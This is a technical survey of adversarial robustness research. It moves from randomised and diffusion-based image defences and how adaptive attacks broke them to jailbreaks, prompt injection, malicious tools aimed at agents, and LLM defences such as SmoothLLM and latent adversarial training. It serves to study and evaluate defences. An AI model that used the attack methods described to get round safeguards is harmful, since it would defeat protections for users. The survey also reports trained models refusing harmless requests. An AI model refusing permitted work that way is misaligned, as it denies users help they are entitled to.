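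The threshold classifier is a weighted vote if the random classifier is a mixture of networks, and a version of randomised smoothing if the random classifier adds noise to its input, though the share of the vote needed to win may differ from one half. So with two classes, some form of voting is always at least as robust as drawing one answer at random.

This does not conflict with the result for an attacker who is penalised for each change, because the threshold argument requires that changes carry no penalty. It also does not rule out gains within a limited set of classifiers. In one of the paper's examples, the best linear classifier has a risk of ⅓, while an equal mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of ¼. The deterministic classifier that matches the mixture is not linear. It may also take more computation, since a weighted vote runs every member, while a mixture runs only one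 per input. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw this saving as the main attraction of mixtures.

### Three points that need a coin

The threshold argument fails with three or more classes. Suppose three equally likely points of different classes lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9ε, and the attacker can move each by up to ε in l_2 distance. The discs of radius ε around any two of the points overlap, because 1.9ε is less than 2ε. But the centre of the triangle is 1.9ε/√3, or about 1.10ε, from each corner, so no position lies in all three discs.

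A deterministic classifier protects a point only if it gives that point's label everywhere in the point's disc. It can't do this for two points at once, because it has to choose one label where their discs overlap. It therefore protects at most one of the three points, so its risk is at least ⅔.

A randomised classifier can pick each of the two possible labels with probability ½ in each overlap, and give the only possible label elsewhere. Wherever the attacker moves a point, the classifier is right at least half the time, so the risk is ½. No classifier does better, because the probabilities of the two labels in each overlap add up to at most 1, and so do the guaranteed accuracies of any two points. Adding these bounds for the three pairs shows that the average guaranteed accuracy is at most ½.

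The coin flip can even be a choice between two classifiers that each protect none of the points. Suppose the points are numbered 1, 2 and 3 clockwise. In each overlap, one classifier gives the label of the point that comes first going clockwise, and the other gives the label of the point that comes next. Each classifier is wrong in one of the two overlaps next to every point, so both have a risk of 1. But they are wrong in different overlaps, so the attacker has to guess which overlap to move the point into.

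Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extended this example, which came from earlier work, to any finite set of points. Let ω_i be the probability of point i, and q_i the accuracy that the classifier guarantees for it. The best robust accuracy is the largest possible value of

Σ_i ω_i q_i, where the q_i of any points with different classes and a common overlap add up to at most 1.

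A deterministic classifier must set each q_i to 0 or 1, while a randomised one can also use values in between. In the triangle, the best deterministic choice is (1, 0, 0) and the best randomised choice is (½, ½, ½). Now take K classes with one point each, arranged in enough dimensions that every two balls overlap but no three do. The best deterministic accuracy is then 1/K, while a randomised classifier can still guarantee ½. With ten classes, that is 10% compared with 50%.

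### How much randomness can gain

The triangle example does not work under l_inf, where the norm balls are boxes. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common point, because along each axis, intervals that overlap in pairs have a point in common. The attacker can move all three inputs to that point, so no classifier, random or not, can guarantee accuracy above ⅓.

Randomising can still improve robustness under l_inf when five points form a ring. Suppose each point's ball overlaps only the balls of its two neighbours, and neighbours have different classes, which requires three classes. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, or 40%, because any three would include two neighbours. A classifier that chooses between the two neighbours' classes with equal probability in each overlap guarantees 50% expected accuracy under attack.

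Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that randomness can help only if the data contain one of three structures: a group of points that overlap in pairs but have no common overlap, as in the triangle; an odd ring of five or more points in the pattern of overlaps; or such a ring with overlapping and non-overlapping pairs exchanged. None of these can occur with two classes, because only overlaps between points of different classes count. Three points that all conflict need three classes, and with two classes the labels around a ring have to alternate, so its length must be even. Even when one of the structures is present, randomness may not help, because the gain also depends on how likely each point is. Checking for the structures is fairly easy, but deciding whether the gain reaches a given size is computationally hard in general.

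They also used larger patterns to construct examples under every l_p norm with p above 1, including l_inf, in which the gain comes as close to ½ as desired. The gain can never exceed ½, because randomness can at most halve the lowest achievable risk. If a randomised classifier is right more than half the time at every point in an input's norm ball, a majority vote over its answers is always right there too. The vote can therefore fail only on inputs where the randomised classifier's worst-case error is at least ½, and the share of such inputs is at most twice its average risk. For example, if the best randomised classifier has a risk of 5%, some deterministic one has a risk of at most 10%.

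In theory, such a vote needs infinitely many draws, but Ahmadi and colleagues proved that a finite set of random draws, chosen in advance, comes close. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues did not check whether real image datasets contain odd rings. Two images conflict only if they belong to different classes and lie within 2ε of each other, which is 16/255 under the usual l_inf limit. If no images conflict, a perfect deterministic classifier exists and randomness cannot improve on it. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images look like another class, which suggests that a few conflicts exist, but isolated conflicts between pairs of images are not enough for randomness to help. The theorems of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also compare the best possible deterministic and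 random classifiers, while trained networks make many errors that neither would have to make. The theory allows a useful mixture of networks, but the measured gains of boosted adversarial training were not an example of one.

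## Randomness again, in image cleaning and multi-resolution ensembles (2022 to 2026)

In 2022, a randomised defence again appeared more robust than adversarial training. It used purification, which tries to remove an attacker's change from an image before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. Athalye and colleagues had broken or weakened two early purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, but image generators had improved greatly since then. Purification is also practical because the classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier is trained only on unaltered images, so it isn't tied to one norm.

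### Adding noise and taking it away

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a method called DiffPure, which has three steps:

1. Shrink the input x slightly and add Gaussian noise, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is noise with standard deviation 1.
2. Remove the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps. Each step subtracts some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
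3. Pass the result to the classifier.

For CIFAR-10, "Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" added noise up to a tenth of the way along the diffusion model's noise schedule. With the usual schedule, α is about 0.90 at that point, so the added noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − α), or about 0.32, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An adversarial change of 8/255 to a pixel is about 0.06 on that scale.

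Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise is added. Enough noise hides the attack, but too much hides what the picture shows. The proof applies to whole distributions, so it guarantees nothing about a single image. The certified method of Carlini and colleagues also adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, but it takes a vote over thousands of copies, whereas DiffPure classifies one cleaned copy and has no certificate.

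DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design in Nie and colleagues' comparison kept 65.24%. DiffPure's lead was larger for attacks that adversarial training had not prepared for. With a smaller classifier, it kept 70.9% at an l_2 limit of 1.0 and 55.0% against warps, compared with 34.9% and 46.4% for Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual training. The attacks took so much computation that Nie and colleagues ran them on only 512 images.

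When Nie and colleagues removed the noise with a deterministic version of step 2, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence more robust. Another explanation is that AutoAttack works better when the denoising doesn't change from one attack step to the next.

### The cost of a gradient

An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Each step runs a large network, and standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results from every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The gradient is also noisy because the defence draws new random numbers at the start and at every step.

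Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images by solving a second differential equation instead of storing them. They averaged over 20 random draws, following EOT. The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but the numerical solver makes small errors that carry over into the computed gradient.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a version of the defence that fits in memory because it removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

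| Gradient | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner skipped on the way back (BPDA) | PGD with EOT | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Version with few steps | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Version with few steps | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |

The better gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. Plain PGD with EOT also lowered accuracy by almost 17 points more than AutoAttack did, probably because AutoAttack's gradient attacks return to the best point found so far, which may have scored well only because of a favourable random draw.

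The attack used 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image. If the short version has five denoising steps, the attack runs the diffusion model forwards and backwards 20,000 times per image.

GDMP, a cleaner that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, lost even more. Its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Without the steering, accuracy was 38.44%, so steering meant to preserve the image had also preserved the adversarial changes. The adjoint method had also overestimated the robustness of an adversarially trained network with a component based on differential equations. That network's accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients but 49.28% with direct ones, lower than the 53.69% for the same network without the component.

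Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Under Lee and Kim's attack, however, cleaning the input before classifying it lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. This is plausibly because adversarial training had prepared the classifier only for small changes, and the cleaner makes larger ones.

Lee and Kim then built a better cleaner, which uses eight rounds of noise and denoising and a vote over ten runs. It kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.01% for an adversarially trained network of the same size under PGD. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 42.15%, slightly more than the 39.11% for adversarial training. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim did not design a new attack for their cleaner, so the cleaner's figures may be too high.

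### The same image, ten times

A defence that draws fresh noise for each query gives an attacker who resubmits the same image a new chance of an error each time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* compares such a defence with one that keeps its noise fixed. If fresh noise gives the correct label with probability p, N independent tries are all correct with probability p^N. When p is 0.9, the probability that ten tries are all correct is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A classifier that chose its noise once and kept it would give the same answer every time, so its probability of being correct on all ten tries would still be 0.9.

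For a given average accuracy, how much this matters depends on how the errors are spread across images. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on every image would get only 35% of images right ten times in a row. One that is always right on 90% of images and always wrong on the others would get 90% right all ten times.

Measurements on DiffPure fall between these two cases. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports results from submitting each CIFAR-10 image ten times. DiffPure's clean accuracy averaged 89.99%, but it classified only 73.69% of images correctly all ten times. Without DiffPure, the classifier was 95.81% accurate. An attacker who can submit each unaltered image ten times therefore gets at least one error on 26% of images with the defence and 4% without it.

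Collaert and colleagues also ran DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion cleaners. Ordinary EOT averages over all random draws, including those for which no allowed change to the image causes a misclassification. DiffHammer looks for the vulnerable draws and concentrates on them, which resembles the reasoning behind the ARC attack on mixtures of networks. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their tests.

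| Attack | Average over ten tries | Right all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.99% | 73.69% |
| BPDA | 71.74% | 41.40% |
| DiffHammer | 40.64% | 17.70% |

DiffHammer's average is about six points below the accuracy Lee and Kim measured, while the drop from one try to ten is 23 points.

Voting over many noisy copies does not remove the problem. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with up to 100 copies per vote. Even with 100 copies, accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise as the attacker made more tries.

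### Defences with fixed noise

The same paper tests whether fresh noise at least helps against an attacker who has only one try. It makes three randomised defences deterministic by resetting the random number generator before every classification, and runs gradient attacks on both versions.

For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five copies. For a cleaner based on an energy model (a network that scores how natural an image looks), the results were nearly identical even with one copy. DiffPure, by contrast, kept 88% accuracy under AutoAttack's APGD with fresh noise but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and using three matched fresh noise.

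The paper concludes that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising, since 67% is about three quarters of 88%. But 88% is close to DiffPure's clean accuracy and far above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured, so the attack on the fresh-noise version almost completely failed. The paper also describes the first noise as DiffPure's only random step, although Nie and colleagues add more noise at every denoising step. If that later noise stayed random, 67% is too high as well.

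The 83% accuracy measured with two patterns also suggests a weak attack. If accuracy under attack is 67% with either pattern alone, the attacker can fool each one on 33% of images. Attacking only one pattern would cause errors half the time on those images, leaving accuracy at 83.5% at most. The measured accuracy is barely lower, so the attack gained almost nothing from having access to the second pattern.

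Without randomness, an evaluator can also use attacks that need consistent outputs. The paper's Subspace Gridsweep picks one to six directions in the space of images and tries a grid of points along them. It then checks whether PGD, restricted to those directions, also finds adversarial examples for the same images. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD succeeded on 92% of the images for which any method found an adversarial example, and ten restarts succeeded on all of them. On k-winners-take-all, whose loss is discontinuous, a single run succeeded on 63% and twenty restarts on 91%, compared with 95% for the grid. A large gap between PGD and the grid is a sign of gradient masking.

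### Compression and randomness

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion cleaning moves attacked images further from the originals on average, whereas removing the attacker's change would bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average l_2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 before cleaning to 3.64 after it.

Most of that distance comes from the random draws. When Liu and Wei cleaned a single image many times with fresh noise, the results lay a typical distance of 3.28 from their centre. When they fixed the noise and cleaned many slightly altered copies of the image, the copies moved closer together, from a typical distance of 1.00 to 0.24. The cleaner moves an image and its close variants together to a new place that depends on the noise, and shrinks the distances between them. This makes the attacker's change smaller before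 it reaches the classifier.

The attack and the test used the same noise so that the two effects could be separated. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and under BPDA on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Dataset | Fresh noise | Fresh noise, attack with EOT | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

The paper cites a concurrent study by another group that controlled the random draws in the same way and found that DiffPure's accuracy fell to 16.8%.

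The accuracy that remains with fixed noise depends closely on how much the cleaner compresses small changes to the image. With 10 steps of noise, the CIFAR-10 cleaner shrank small random changes to 55% of their length and kept 0.1% accuracy. With 100 steps it shrank them to 23% and kept 23.7%, and with 150 steps to 20% and kept 35.3%. Changes that turn one realistic picture into another shrink much less, so an attacker can still use them.

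Liu and Wei attribute the rest of the measured robustness to gradient masking. They conclude that EOT is a poor attack, since the changes it found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best change for the noise actually drawn. But an attacker who has to choose a change before the draw cannot aim at that draw, so even the best possible attack on a randomised defence might have a low correlation with the best change for that draw.

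Part of the difference may be real robustness because there may be no single change that fools the defence under every noise pattern, as with mixtures of networks. A defence with fresh noise is at least as robust to a single try as its fixed-noise versions are on average. The fixed-noise results of 16.8% and 23.7% therefore show how robust DiffPure is when the attacker knows the draw, not its true robustness. DiffHammer's average of 40.64% is an upper bound for one try with fresh noise, and the true value may be well below it.

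### Whether to keep the randomness

The benefit of fresh noise depends on how many tries the attacker gets. With one try, DiffPure's best measured accuracy under attack is 40.64% with fresh noise and roughly 17–24% with known, fixed noise. With ten tries, accuracy with fresh noise drops to 17.70%, while accuracy with fixed noise stays the same because the model gives the same answer every time. Ten tries therefore seem to remove most or all of the advantage, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different attacks and slightly different set-ups.

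Keeping the fixed noise secret would not combine both benefits. Under the usual threat model, a defence cannot depend on a permanent secret, and an attacker could still make ten different adversarial examples and submit each one once.

The case for keeping the noise is stronger in randomised smoothing, because the certificate relies on independent samples that the attacker could not have prepared for. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* acknowledges that the certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the noise in advance, even though fixing the noise made no difference in its experiments. A defender who wants both a certificate and a consistent answer would need to remove the randomness with a method like that of Ahmadi and colleagues.

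### Replies from defenders

Later papers on purification largely adopted Lee and Kim's test. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) follows their settings and reports the best results among cleaners. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) also treats PGD with EOT as the hard case, but uses five draws per step instead of Lee and Kim's twenty. Because the gradients are so noisy, using fewer draws can make a cleaner look more robust than it is.

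Collaert and colleagues defend randomness more directly. One version of their cleaner, FlowPure, learns a deterministic path from attacked images to clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this version had 96.00% accuracy on clean images and 92.23% against PGD attackers who knew the classifier but didn't know about the cleaner. DiffHammer reduced its accuracy to 1.17%. A random version kept 43.12% against DiffHammer, or 21.87% over ten tries, slightly more than DiffPure. The two versions also differ in their training and in how much noise they add, so randomness may not account for the whole gap.

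They concede that no cleaner they tested gives useful protection against an attacker with full access, and that adversarial training does better against such an attacker. They think researchers should pay more attention to attackers who don't know about the cleaner, because those attackers are more realistic.

Räber and colleagues tested cleaners with no randomness. These networks compress an image and rebuild it, and some can add plausible detail so that the result looks like a natural photograph. On ImageNet at 4/255, increasing this realism raised accuracy under attack from 26.68% to 39.00% for one network and from 16.30% to 34.50% for another. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 5.19%. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the gain, but most of their attacks took only ten PGD steps, and several defences described earlier failed only when the attacker took many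 more.

### Why BPDA fails on diffusion cleaners

Before 2023, many evaluations of purification relied on BPDA as the strongest attack available. BPDA assumes that a cleaner hardly changes the image. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped how several cleaners change an unattacked image. Blurring filters and JPEG returned nearly the same image, so the approximation was reasonable. Diffusion cleaners made large, structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA computed the gradient of a quite different function from the actual defence. Liu and Wei's distance measurements support this explanation, since cleaning moved images about three times as far as the attack had.

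Wang and colleagues also tested how well attacks transfer between cleaners. They computed each attack on a diffusion cleaner with three denoising steps, then submitted the resulting image to other cleaners in front of the same ImageNet classifier. They didn't use the targets' gradients or outputs. At 4/255, BPDA with EOT fooled DiffPure on 15.8% of images, while PGD with EOT, which used gradients through the three denoising steps, fooled it on 63.6%. The PGD attack's success rate averaged 80.4% across eight cleaners and the undefended classifier.

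This weakens the case for testing cleaners against attackers who are unaware of them, because an attacker who only suspects a cleaner is in use can develop the attack against a publicly available one. The attacker in this experiment knew the classifier exactly, but so did the attackers in Collaert and colleagues' easier test.

### An ensemble over resolutions

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble everything everywhere, which uses neither a diffusion model nor adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each before and after scaling it back up, and applies random shifts and changes of colour and contrast. A single network processes the whole stack. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

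1. For each layer, subtract the highest score, so that the layer's favourite class has a score of 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. Take the third-highest remaining score for each class, and choose the class for which this is largest.

The rule is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from determining the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the best on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 result is higher than the best there. They also showed that an attack with no size limit, aimed at the class "cat", produced cat-like features on a blank image. Adversarially trained networks behave the same way, so this looked like evidence of usable gradients and real robustness.

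Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then always succeed, but the original succeeded only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the random numbers.

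They then trained the defence with its public code, which gave somewhat lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the larger models in the original paper. They attacked it in stages, and the table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255. Each of the last four rows adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
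| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average of the layers' scores during the attack. The attacker optimised the image against this version of the network, then submitted it to the real defence. This worked better than attacking the real defence directly, so CrossMax had been masking the gradients. Randomness also made the attack harder, and Zhang and colleagues, who used only existing techniques, needed up to 100 random draws per attack step to overcome it.

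The cat-like patterns turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but so do some networks that aren't robust. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken ME-Net, an earlier defence that also had interpretable gradients.

The first version of this evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each one's limit from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times too large. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence.

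## Language models and agents, where no norm fits the attack (2023 to 2026)

From 2023, researchers applied adversarial training and randomisation to large language models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The image defences mostly assumed an attacker who follows gradients and stays inside a norm ball, and neither assumption fits these attacks.

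### Gradients that only guide a search

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. The gradient shows how a small shift in an embedding would change the answer, but the shifted vector usually matches no token. An attacker who can send only text has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient does not reliably predict the effect of such a large change. Trying every string is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ strings of twenty tokens.

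The best-known gradient attack on text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and then runs the model to compare them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that its usual settings take 500 steps of 512 queries each to find one string of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, compared with 20 gradient computations for a 20-step PGD attack on an image.

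### No ball around a prompt

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Javier Rando and colleagues explain why text has no natural norm limit. The right answer for an image depends on the image, so the attacker must stay close to the original for an error to count. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to, and the model should withhold harmful instructions whatever the prompt says, so the attacker can use any prompt.

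Counting changed words is a poor way to measure how much a prompt's meaning has changed, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a translation preserves it while changing every word. It isn't clear which prompts should count as attacks. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the answer is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Some threat models also let the attacker fine-tune the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

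### Adversarial training on embeddings

R2D2, an early method, ran GCG inside the training loop, which took 2,570 passes through the model per adversarial example. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues avoided GCG's search over tokens in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) by attacking the embeddings directly. Their attacker can shift each token's embedding by an l_2 distance of up to ε, which they set to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. The shifted embeddings need not correspond to any text, so the attack can use ordinary gradient steps, and ten are enough.

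For each harmful request x, the training data contain a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the shift δ that makes ŷ most likely. Their method, CAT, then lowers the average of

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ come from ordinary conversations. The first term makes the refusal more likely, the second makes the harmful answer less likely, and the third keeps the model useful. A variant called CAPO drops the third term. It moves the gap between the first two log-probabilities, measured relative to the original model, towards a fixed target, so training gains nothing by widening the gap without end.

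This took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. In an attack called PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Against Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. No attack in the main tests succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, though PAIR still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. These tests used only 40 harmful requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%.

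Fine-tuning without the embedding attack did not improve robustness, so the gain came from the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of one small model. One attack step worked about as well as ten but reduced usefulness slightly more.

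Adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands. It had partly learned to refuse requests based on their style, which also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests in other styles. Common benchmarks had missed the needless refusals because they leave out the chat format that marks a user's turn, and the model refused much more often with it. Models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer of 40 harmless commands, but they also reacted to style.

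According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 method called MixAT puts real text back into training by combining embedding attacks with some token-level ones, at a similar running time.

### Adversarial training on activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the network. They write the model as g(f(x)), where f turns the prompt into internal activations and g turns these into an answer. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

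L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ),

the loss on the harmful answer. Training then lowers the loss on the refusal with δ in place. Their hope was that activations represent meaning more directly than tokens do, so one small change there could stand for many different prompts.

The attack runs PGD at four layers spread through the network, with a separate l_2 limit at each, and changes only the activations at prompt positions. Since no limit on activations corresponds to a set of prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The last column gives results for refusal training with both embedding and latent attacks added, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

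| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With both kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Most successful of six attacks | 48.8% | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone and lowered knowledge accuracy by about 2.5 points. The attack success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted harmless answers as successes. Sheshadri and colleagues thought that, in some cases, most of the recorded successes were false.

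A month later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported a much less favourable result in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to attack defended models through an ordinary chat window, with up to 30 minutes per attempt. Against latent adversarial training, the testers succeeded on 75.4% of 240 harmful requests, compared with 10.0% for six automated attacks combined. The testers' successful attempts took 17 minutes on average.

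The testers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had a single turn, so the two figures measure different threats. Li and colleagues did not give testers the undefended model, so the result does not show how much the training helped against people. One tester found the defended model only marginally harder to break than normal Llama 3, though others rated it among the hardest they had tried. Testers also noticed that it sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one. The automatic count of 99.8% in the table came from separate requests, so it would not include refusals caused by an earlier refusal in the same conversation.

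### Random changes to the prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, brought randomisation to language models. They had noticed that the strings found by GCG are fragile, and that changing a tenth of the characters usually makes them fail. Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
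3. Let an automatic judge decide which answers are harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority.

Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. When the defence used more than six copies of each request, with characters swapped at random, the rate fell below 1% for both models. PAIR depends less on exact characters, and the defence only halved its success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4.

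The defence multiplies the computation needed for every answer by N, and the damaged text makes the model less accurate. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, and report similar robustness with no loss of accuracy. The robustness result is hard to understand, because when an attack is fragile, the changed copies look harmless while the original prompt still works.

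SmoothLLM's certificate is much weaker than the one randomised smoothing gives for images, which covers every attack within a radius. SmoothLLM's assumes that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* and found that the attack success rate falls gradually as more characters change. In one of their fitted curves, 9.7% of attacks still work after ten changes, and the rate levels off near 4%. Their own certificate assumes only that attacks fail with a certain probability. A defender has to estimate that probability from known attacks, so the guarantee does not extend to new ones.

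Robey and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack. Character changes have no derivative, so they attacked a smooth substitute for the defence, then tried the resulting attacks on the defence itself. These did no better than ordinary GCG, which may mean only that the adaptive attack was weak.

An attack that does not depend on exact characters gets past SmoothLLM easily. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its meaning-based attack succeeded 92% of the time without SmoothLLM and 96–100% with it. PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to 48–62% in the same tests. The paper suggests that prompts damaged by SmoothLLM look unlike those the model learned to refuse.

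The vote itself may also contribute, because it suppresses fragile attacks and strengthens sturdy ones. If each changed copy of an attack succeeds 10% of the time, a majority of ten copies almost never succeeds, but if the rate is 80%, a majority succeeds 97% of the time. In response, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces character noise with random changes that keep the meaning.

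SmoothLLM is less suited to agents, which are models that act for a user, for example by calling software tools. *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024) tested attacks that plant a malicious tool among the ones an agent can choose from. With GPT as the model, SmoothLLM reduced how often the search step picked out the planted tool from 99.21% to 41.71% of cases. But once the tool had been picked out, the model called it about as often as it did without SmoothLLM.

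### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve language-model defences by fitting a strong attack to each, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for thirteen image defences. The twelve did not include CAT, latent adversarial training or SmoothLLM. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the defences.

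Three of the twelve defences train the model on attacks generated beforehand or by fairly weak methods. One of these had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with single-step training on images, and argue that only training on attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against attacks of the same kind. CAT and latent adversarial training optimise attacks inside the loop, but those attacks are small shifts of vectors, which are a different kind of attack from a conversation with a persistent person.

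Gradients played a minor part. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text itself, such as reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, PGD finds adversarial examples far better than any person could.

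### Harder to define and harder to measure

The undecided threat model also makes results hard to score. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, and that attackers can fool the judge too. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Researchers must also measure usefulness, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, and usefulness is no easier to measure. Companies often update their models without notice, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier tests.

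They address the argument that research has moved from a toy problem to the real one. They agree that showing real weaknesses is worthwhile, but doubt that anyone can measure progress on a problem without a definition. Newer models may resist the average attack better while hardly improving against the worst attacks. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact rules, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length.

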